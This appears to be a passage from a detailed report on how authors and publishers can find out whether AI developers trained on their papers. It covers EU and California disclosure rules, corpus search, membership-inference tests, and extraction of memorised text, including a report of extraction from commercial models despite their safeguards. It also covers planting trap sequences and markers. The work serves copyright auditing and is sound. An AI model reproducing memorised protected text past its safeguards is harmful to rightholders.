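Open licences create almost no record of which papers developers used. They require credit only when a user shares the work, so a company that trains on a CC BY paper and keeps its corpus private doesn't have to list the paper under the licence. The NC term limits the purpose of the copying but doesn't require a report. In the EU, Article 4 may reduce the evidence further, because a company that obeys it deletes its copies once it no longer needs them for mining.

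The remaining documents are the disclosures that some laws require and the corpora that a few developers publish in full.

### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

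The summary covers every stage of training, but not the documents a chatbot looks up while answering. How much detail the developer must give depends on how it got the text.

| Source of the text | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Public datasets that others compiled, such as Common Crawl's archive of the web | Name and link for each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data used; a general description of the rest |
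| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether any such licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |

Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

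The domain list is the most useful field for a journal, but it leaves out pages the developer got through Common Crawl, since the developer then only has to name Common Crawl. A publisher that sold the developer its whole archive doesn't appear at all. The 3% threshold can also hide large scholarly collections. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens, and the whole scientific part of Common Corpus would fall just below that.

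The developer has to state whether it signed the code of practice and describe how it respects opt-outs under Article 4(3), including the protocols it honours, but it doesn't have to list the opt-outs it found. There is no field for the licences of individual works. The developer would have to disclose a licence filter only if it used part of a large public dataset, because it must then explain how it chose that part.

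In its instructions for the form, the Commission warns that some free or open licences may prohibit uses "relating to model training", but it doesn't name any. The warning fits a dataset whose owner wrote such a ban into its terms better than it fits the Creative Commons licences.

The Commission left out individual works on purpose. The Act requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and protects trade secrets, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightholders' questions about domains missing from the list. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission also settled for broad ranges where precise figures were possible. For example, the top range for text covers everything over 10 trillion tokens.

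### What a complete summary would show about the illustrative paper

If the company in the invented example filled in the template fully, its domain list might include the journal's website and arxiv.org. Under the 10% threshold, a developer that crawled five million domains would have to list 500,000, and a site with thousands of full articles would probably be among them. The four authors would learn that the company had crawled the site and trained on something from it, but not whether their article was included.

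PubMed Central would be harder to spot. The template requires only the last two parts of a web address, so the archive would appear as nih.gov, along with all other pages of the US National Institutes of Health. If the company used the archive's bulk download, PubMed Central would probably count as a public dataset, and the company would have to name it only above the 3% threshold.

The summary also couldn't show which version the company copied or its licence. An entry for arxiv.org could refer to the CC BY preprint or only to the CC0 abstract. The collection dates would cover the whole crawl, but to rely on its reservation, the publisher would need the date on which the company copied this article.

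### Disclosure in California

California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly by 1 January 2026, according to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law firm Jones Day (2025) says the description must cover items including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data include copyrighted material. The ownership requirement goes further than the EU template. The business news site PYMNTS points out that the Act doesn't define how much detail the required "high-level summary" needs. The Act also doesn't require any disclosure about opt-outs.

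The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither identifies a specific dataset. A developer can truthfully disclose that its data include copyrighted articles without identifying any of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the Californian and European rules partly to academics who wanted "nutrition facts" for AI. Such a label gives readers a rough idea of what went into a model, but it's little use for finding out whether a particular paper was included. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws won't build accountability while the practices and reasoning behind datasets stay hidden. For scholarly text, those practices include whether the developer checked licences.

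A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used and to respond to rightholders' requests about their own works. Opponents, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that developers have no usable registry of works to check against. The US Copyright Office's catalogue covers only registered works, and it lists titles and claimants, not text that software could compare with a corpus.

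This objection is strong for photographs and blog posts but weaker for recent journal articles, since most have a DOI that anyone can look up in Crossref for free. A DOI doesn't prove who owns the copyright, though, so a developer would still have to work out whether the person asking is entitled to an answer.

### What the largest developers have published

The big companies were slow to comply. By December 2025, OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). A search in January 2026 found five summaries, including a Microsoft document that only resembled one (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

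Many more public summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the providers named the websites it crawled. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one.

The largest developers reveal little about their scholarly sources. Examples include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and an NVIDIA summary for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL.

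| Developer | Large public datasets named | Websites crawled | Opt-out signals respected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Common Crawl | Types only, including "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" | robots.txt |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Types only, including "document sharing sites, and math sites" | robots.txt, "where appropriate" |
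| Google | None | Types only, including "research sectors" | robots.txt and Google's own opt-out setting |
| NVIDIA | A list that includes data from arXiv | Left blank | robots.txt and rightholders' metadata |

The template clearly asks developers to list domain names, but the Commission's notice gives them some excuse for writing descriptions instead, because it calls the list a summary in "narrative form".

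Anthropic mentions neither journals nor papers. Its "math sites" might include arXiv, but a reader can't tell. OpenAI gives a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026, so a publisher that added a reservation in 2024 can't tell whether its papers were collected before or after that. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, when its training-data summary was already due, but the first version is dated 2 July 2026.

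NVIDIA is the most specific of the developers, listing "arXiv-derived OCR and equation data" eleven times, each time with a link to arXiv's page on bulk downloads. (OCR is software that reads text from images.) These entries identify the source but not which papers NVIDIA used or under what licences. For its later Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA also lists "academic papers and patents" among the types of text.

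None of the four developers mentions the TDM Reservation Protocol, although NVIDIA's reference to metadata could include it. They also give no assurance that they will respect a prohibition stated only in a journal's footer.

The AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method of Blankvoort and colleagues. Their 242 checks cover how clear and complete the answers are, and the more important checks count for more. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's gets C and D+. The best grades go to Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, and to others that publish their data, including Apertus.

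A good grade doesn't always mean an informative document. The image company Bria scored 87% for transparency in the January assessment, partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. A developer that bought all its papers from publishers could score as well without naming any journals.

The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries would be much more useful if the developers named the versions of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated versions and offers a public index of the pages in each, so a publisher could search for its article's address and see when Common Crawl captured it. The developer might still have filtered the page out before training, but the publisher would know where the page could have come from.

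According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026 and has also launched a complaint tool. A publisher could complain that a developer left the publisher's domain names off its list. The developer might then complete the list, but the Office still wouldn't investigate whether the developer used a particular article.

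### Searching corpora that are public

When a developer publishes its corpus, anyone can look for a paper in it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data of its Olmo language models. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with that data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
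2. It keeps the runs made of the least common words, since stock phrases appear everywhere.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the conversation and shows them beside the answer.

The speed comes from an index called infini-gram, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a passage among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

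OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer, so it can't find a paper the answer doesn't quote. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model took them from there. An author looking for a particular paper is better off searching the index or the corpus files directly.

Searching by identifier is the easiest way to find a paper in a corpus, if the corpus kept identifiers. Papers in peS2o keep their ID numbers from the Semantic Scholar index, so an author can look up a DOI there, get the number and search the corpus for it. But Semantic Scholar often combines a preprint and the published article in one record, so a match may not show which version the corpus contains.

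A search for an exact passage can show which version of a paper a developer used. In the invented paper, a sentence added during peer review appears only in the final article, and one that was cut appears only in the preprint. Only a record of the source would distinguish the journal's copy from PubMed Central's, because their text is the same.

Text cleaning causes many exact searches to fail. Software that extracts text from a PDF may leave a hyphen where a word broke across two lines, merge two columns or garble an equation. The safest search phrase is 10 to 15 consecutive ordinary words from the middle of a paragraph, without numbers, citations or hyphens, and it's worth trying several. Reading the text around a match can help show whether it comes from the paper itself or from another paper that quotes it.

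If a developer collected both the preprint and the published article but removed one as a near-duplicate, a search of the corpus finds only the other, even though the developer downloaded both. A published corpus is therefore good evidence of what the model learned from, but incomplete evidence of what the developer copied. A later release may also omit papers removed after complaints, so the search has to use the version on which the developer trained the model.

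### A record for each paper

A useful record would be made when the developer downloads a paper, before cleaning removes the evidence. It would need six fields. For the three copies of the invented paper, a company that downloaded them all in March 2024 would record the following:

| Field | arXiv preprint | Journal's website | PubMed Central |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | arXiv number | DOI | DOI and the archive's own number |
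| Version | Preprint, first version | Final article | Final article |
| Source | arXiv bulk download | Address of the web page | PubMed Central bulk download |
| Licence shown | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 | CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 |
| Reservation status | None found | Footer reserves mining and AI training; no machine-readable signal found | None found |
| Date of access | 4 March 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 18 March 2024 |

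The version and licence would show that the company had commercial permission to copy only the preprint. The source would show which site's terms might apply, and the reservation status and date would give a court the facts it needs under Article 4. "None found" is worth recording too, because it shows that the company looked. The company should also note what it checked, since a crawler that reads only robots.txt will miss a reservation in a PDF's metadata.

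A 500-character record for each of the 11.8 million articles in PubMed Central would take about six gigabytes in total, so storage is not an obstacle. Open corpora such as Common Corpus already record some of this information, but not whether anyone had reserved the rights.

Commercial developers are more likely to object that a full list would expose their choice of data to competitors. They could instead keep the records private and let an author look up the entries for a paper by its DOI or arXiv number. This would extend the Commission's voluntary suggestion from domains to articles, and it would reveal little about the rest of the corpus unless somebody ran queries in bulk. The author would still have to trust the developer's answer or find a way to test the model.

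## Testing a model for papers it was trained on

An author can test a model even when its developer keeps the training corpus private. A model should predict a paper slightly better if it was trained on that paper, and membership inference is a way to test for that difference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the task as deciding whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and the ability to query the model. They tried it on classifiers, including one trained on hospital discharge records. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because they first used them to show privacy leaks.

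### How the test works

The strongest tests of language models have four steps:

1. The tester runs the paper through the model and records the probability p that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.
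2. The tester trains reference models, some on data that includes the paper and some on data without it, and calculates the paper's loss under each. This gives two distributions of losses.
3. The tester works out how likely the real model's loss is under each distribution and divides one by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio: P(loss | trained with the paper) / P(loss | trained without it). A ratio of 5 means that the observed loss is five times as likely if the paper was in the training data.
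4. The tester picks a threshold and flags every paper whose ratio is above it.

The second step is needed because loss alone mostly measures how predictable a paper is. A review article full of stock phrases can have a low loss under a model that wasn't trained on it. But training the reference models takes by far the most computation, so many tests skip it and use only the target model.

Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of papers in the training data that the test flags, and a false positive rate, the share of other papers that it flags by mistake. Many articles instead report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless for accusing anyone, because an accuser needs a very low false positive rate.

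### What a 1% false positive rate means for 1,000 papers

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 of its papers using a method with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The reliability of the flags depends on how many of those papers the developer trained the model on.

| Papers the developer used | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
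| 300 | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 79% |
| 900 | 45 | 1 | 2% |

These are averages, so some are fractions. If the model was trained on 300 of the papers, the test correctly flags 15, misses 285, and wrongly flags 7 others. If it was trained on 50, most of the flags are wrong, even though the test is the same.

The publisher doesn't know which row describes its case. If it already had good evidence that the developer had downloaded nearly the whole journal, as in the last row, it would hardly need the test. The publisher learns almost nothing from an unflagged paper.

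### Experiments with known training data

A true positive rate of 5% is close to what researchers get for scientific papers. Many earlier results looked better because researchers treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as used in training and later texts as unused, so the tests could partly detect the difference in date. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that tests that need little computation barely beat guessing without that difference.

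Tests that need little compute may have failed only because they had no reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They used 128 reference models for each main test, but this alone did not make the test reliable. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest. When they trained a small model with two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

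The most informative experiment for scholarly text is from KTH in Stockholm. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B, a model with public data and a public recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. They then repeated the 50-billion-token training stage that follows the model's main pretraining, inserting one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents, which is a closer reference than any real tester would have.

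The main results are for 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, one of which was then inserted into its training data once. On average, the insertion lowered a document's loss by 0.022 per token compared with its partner, and the effect went in the expected direction in 85% of pairs. This is very strong evidence that training on a document affects the model's loss on it. But the size of the effect varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false positive rate. Correcting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. For arXiv papers judged against other arXiv papers, the figures were 5.5% before the correction and 12.5% after it.

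Without a reference model, the test did little better than chance. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, and the best of the low-compute scores reached 0.566.

Banaei and colleagues also found several effects that matter for anyone who tests papers:

- Papers that the model saw more often were much easier to detect. The test caught about 6% of arXiv papers seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight, though each of the last three figures rests on only about 100 pairs. Some developers do repeat scholarly text, as Kandpal and colleagues did.
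- Papers that the model had never seen also became easier to predict. Among arXiv papers, this general improvement was 0.042 per token, larger than the 0.023 that came from inserting a particular paper. A model that reads a lot of physics gets better at all physics papers.
- The form of the text mattered. When the model had trained on text from a paper's LaTeX source, a test on text from the PDF found only about a third of the effect.
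- Length helped only up to a point. The first 4,096 tokens of a paper gave nearly all the available evidence.
- Later training that turned the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

The results come from one small model, and the insertions came late in its training. Papers in the main pretraining stage may leave a weaker trace, because much more training follows. Even within the insertion stage, Banaei and colleagues saw the trace of documents inserted early fade to at most about a fifth of its peak by the end.

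### Testing a journal instead of a paper

Small effects become easier to detect when many papers are tested together. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number rises to 14 with a reference model that a tester could train from the public recipe, and to 87 with only an earlier public version of the model. A journal with hundreds of articles is therefore in a far better position to run this test than a single author.

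The test compares papers with similar text that the model was not trained on, and such text is hard to find. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding papers doesn't reduce this error, because they all differ from the posts in the same way. A physics journal would need comparable physics articles that the developer certainly did not have, and almost no article that has been online for a few years qualifies. Articles published after the developer finished collecting data are certainly unused, but they differ in topic and vocabulary.

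### Can a test prove training?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no ordinary test of this kind can prove to a court that a model was trained on a particular paper. The accuser must show the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would flag the paper if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate would require training such models, but outsiders don't know the data or the training method and couldn't afford the runs. They have to estimate the rate some other way, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each of the usual substitutes.

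Papers from after the training cutoff differ from earlier papers for reasons unrelated to training. Comparing papers from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, and another group did this with arXiv papers from either side of OpenLLaMA's February 2023 cutoff. But the developer may have collected arXiv a year before the cutoff, in which case the corpus contains none of the papers from just before it. The comparison also covers only a few weeks of papers.

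A third substitute is to compare the published text with drafts that never went online. But publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on everything except the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of articles about him. The same problem arises with influential papers. Smith and colleagues reported the first metamaterial in 2000, and so many later papers have described it that a model could predict much of the original paper's content without having been trained on it.

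Tests can also flag text that the model was not trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this often happens when a sample closely resembles a training sample. They describe a scenario in which an investigator presents such a test in court and the accused discredits it by running it on similar samples that were not used in training. A preprint and its published version are very similar, so a test may flag one when the model was trained only on the other.

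One of the two main replies to Zhang and colleagues is that a tester can sometimes train a good substitute model. In the KTH experiment, a model trained from the public recipe with the data in a different random order kept 92% of the perfect reference's advantage over guessing. This answers the objection only for developers who publish their recipe and data, and in that case an author can simply search the data.

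The other reply does not try to prove that any single text was used in training. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes producing a list of texts while controlling the share that is wrong, the quantity shown in the last column of the table above. Banaei and colleagues tried a method of this general kind, allowing 5% of the list to be wrong. When half of the candidates from 1,982 arXiv pairs came from the training data, the method listed 48 papers using their better score. When 5% or less did, it listed none. The method limits errors but produces a very short list, and it still depends on having comparable papers that were not used in training.

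A rightholder might also argue that a civil court does not need certainty. In the first row of the table, a flagged paper has a 68% chance of having been in the training data, which is more likely than not, but in the second row the chance is 21%. The rightholder would therefore need outside evidence of how much the developer copied. Zhang and colleagues' objection would also remain, because nobody can verify the 1% false-positive rate.

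### Getting the model to reproduce a passage

Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence of training, because chance is not a plausible explanation when a model continues a short prompt with a long, distinctive passage from a paper. They estimate the risk of coincidence as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If each of 50 tokens had only two plausible choices, there would be about 10<sup>15</sup> possible passages. If these were all equally likely, a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting the paper's passage by luck.

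A model could reproduce formulaic prose from a paper it has never seen. For example, there are few ways to write that researchers cultured cells at 37 °C in 5% carbon dioxide. A tester should use a passage from the paper's argument, keep the prompt short and make sure that the model cannot search the web.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorised text from 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But a tester could get nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying the novel's opening words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports extracting long passages from four commercial models, despite their safeguards against reproducing protected text.

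Results for these famous books are a poor guide to journal articles, which usually have few copies online. For most papers, extraction will find nothing, but that doesn't mean the developer left them out of the training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily membership inference detected it, so a failed extraction doesn't predict the result of membership inference.

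Widely copied abstracts and much-quoted passages are the most likely to give a result but also the most misleading, because the model may have learned the words from an index, a textbook or a review. Extraction shows only that the model learned the words, so the tester has to rule out other sources separately. Extracting a long passage that nobody else quotes is the best evidence that the model was trained on the paper itself.

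### Planting a marker in advance

A rightholder can avoid searching for comparable papers by adding a random marker to its text before publication. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks that number against all the others it might have drawn, by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never saw the article, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. If the publisher counts a rank in the top k of N possible markers as evidence of training, the false positive rate is therefore at most k/N. With 1,000 possible markers and a cutoff at the top ten, it is 1%.

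This works only if the publisher draws the marker at random, nobody else repeats it, and the publisher keeps a record of the draw that a court will believe.

Invented text planted in a paper can help show whether a model was trained on it, but a model rarely learns a short string that it sees once. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put invented sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on them. They could detect these traps with an AUC of 0.75, but only when the sequences were long and repeated many times. Developers remove exact repeats from training data, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examines traps made of slightly changed copies of one sequence.

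A newer proposal, *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), reports a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 for one configuration at a 1% false positive rate. For the publisher with 50 used papers out of 1,000, that would raise the chance that a flagged paper was in the training data from 21% to 79%. But the ratio comes from 36,000 simulated trials, and testing on real models is still future work.

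Scholarly publishers have reasons to hesitate over traps. Invented sentences don't belong in the scientific record, even if readers can't see them, because other researchers mine the same files. Text cleaning may remove hidden strings from web pages. For papers already online, traps can only be added to later copies.

Watermarking, the other method that Zhang and colleagues accept, puts a faint statistical pattern into a text's word choices. Detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but no journal supplies close to 5% of a large corpus, and few authors would let software choose their words for this purpose.

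### Which copy did the developer use?

Even a perfect test would leave the main legal question open for many papers. If a test proved that the company in the invented example trained its model on the paper's text, the company's legal position would still depend on whether it took the text from arXiv, the journal's site or PubMed Central, and the test can't show which source it used.

The test also can't show when a paper was copied, and so whether a reservation was already in place. Nor can it show whether the source was legal, because a paper that is free on the journal's site has the same words on a pirate site. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar reads the mining exception as not allowing developers to use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

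Differences between versions can help a little, as they do in a corpus search. If the model reproduces a passage added during peer review, the preprint can't be the only source. But membership inference needs more text than such a passage usually contains. In the KTH experiment, the AUC was 0.587 when Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of a paper, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096.

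A planted marker could show which copy of a paper a model was trained on, since a publisher can put it in the copy on its own site and leave it out of the file it sends to PubMed Central. If testing shows that the model was trained on the marker, the text came from the publisher's site, directly or through someone who copied it. This is the only kind of test that could connect a model to a particular notice, but the marker, like other traps, needs to be repeated.

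Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, came closest to testing how training text was obtained. They separated the public samples of 34 O'Reilly Media books from the paywalled text, because a model's knowledge of the paywalled text would suggest that somebody got past the paywall. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini scored close to chance on the paywalled text, at 0.54 and 0.56. They call their results preliminary, partly because the sample is small. This approach doesn't work for open access papers, since every reader gets the full text.

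Records settle the question of source much better than tests do. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to audit a model for copyright. A publisher could more realistically use it earlier in a dispute, to persuade a court or regulator to ask for the download logs. Testing a whole journal suits that purpose if the publisher can find comparable articles.

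### The evidence in Like Company v Google

Like Company had much weaker evidence against Google than any of these tests would give. Its example was an article published on one of its sites on 21 July 2023, about a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise the article, naming the website and the subject. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, as well as critics' worries about the environment. None of this was in the article.

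A summary like this is weak evidence of training. The prompt supplied the site, the singer and the plan, so the model could write about the subject without any memory of the article. Gemini could also look up web pages while answering. Szpunar writes in a heading of his opinion that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google trained on these articles, but he later accepts that the chatbot presumably used them to answer users. Training and live retrieval can produce the same kind of answer, but they raise different legal questions.

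At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged a risk that its models memorise text. According to Hong, who covered the case for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation can't be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. GEMA, by contrast, showed the Munich court near-verbatim lyrics.

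An open access author who gets a good summary of their own paper from a chatbot is in the same position as Like Company. The model may have looked the paper up, or learned about it from the abstract and from papers that cite it.

### The auditor's own right to copy

Auditors also have to copy papers, both those they suspect a model was trained on and those they use for comparison, so they face the same legal questions as developers. Scoring a text to find out whether a model was trained on it fits the EU's definition of text and data mining, since it is an automated analysis that produces information.

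A university in the EU can therefore rely on the research exception in Article 3. A commercial audit firm has to use Article 4, and a reservation meant for AI companies also excludes the firm. A publisher that hires the firm can give permission for the papers whose rights it controls, but not for other publishers' papers that the firm needs for comparison. The firm could use Singapore's exception but not the UK's. In the United States, an audit has a good claim to fair use, because it produces a finding about the model and doesn't substitute for the papers.

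Where no exception applies, the auditor needs a licence, and whether an NC licence covers the audit depends on the audit's purpose. CC BY-NC probably covers a university group studying memorisation on a public grant, but probably not a firm paid to test papers from a publisher's rivals to support a claim for damages.

Under the reasoning of the US rulings in favour of FedEx Office and Office Depot, a non-profit authors' group that wanted to publish its findings could perhaps pay a firm to run the test. Those rulings were about photocopying, though, and an audit firm makes more of its own decisions than a copy shop does. A paid auditor can avoid the problem by choosing comparison papers under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC BY-ND, which allow commercial use.

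The ND term doesn't stop anyone from running a test. Under version 4.0, the auditor may even write altered versions for comparison. ND becomes relevant when the auditor wants to share the test set so that others can repeat the audit:

| What the auditor shares | Under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 |
| --- | --- |
| DOIs, passage positions, labels and scores, without the text | No permission needed for the papers |
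| Unaltered papers or excerpts, with credit | Permitted for non-commercial purposes |
| Papers with annotations written into the text | Doubtful; may count as sharing an adaptation |
| Paraphrases, translations or passages with changed wording | No permission |

In some tests, a model has to pick the original passage out from paraphrases of it. An auditor who uses such a test on papers under a NoDerivatives (ND) licence can publish the method and the scores but not the paraphrases. The EU's research exception doesn't cover publishing them either.

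The safest test set is a file of DOIs, character positions and labels, with a program that fetches each paper and rebuilds the passages. As with LAION's list of links, each user then needs their own right to copy the papers. This also avoids putting another copy of the comparison papers online, where a crawler might collect it and spoil those papers for later tests.
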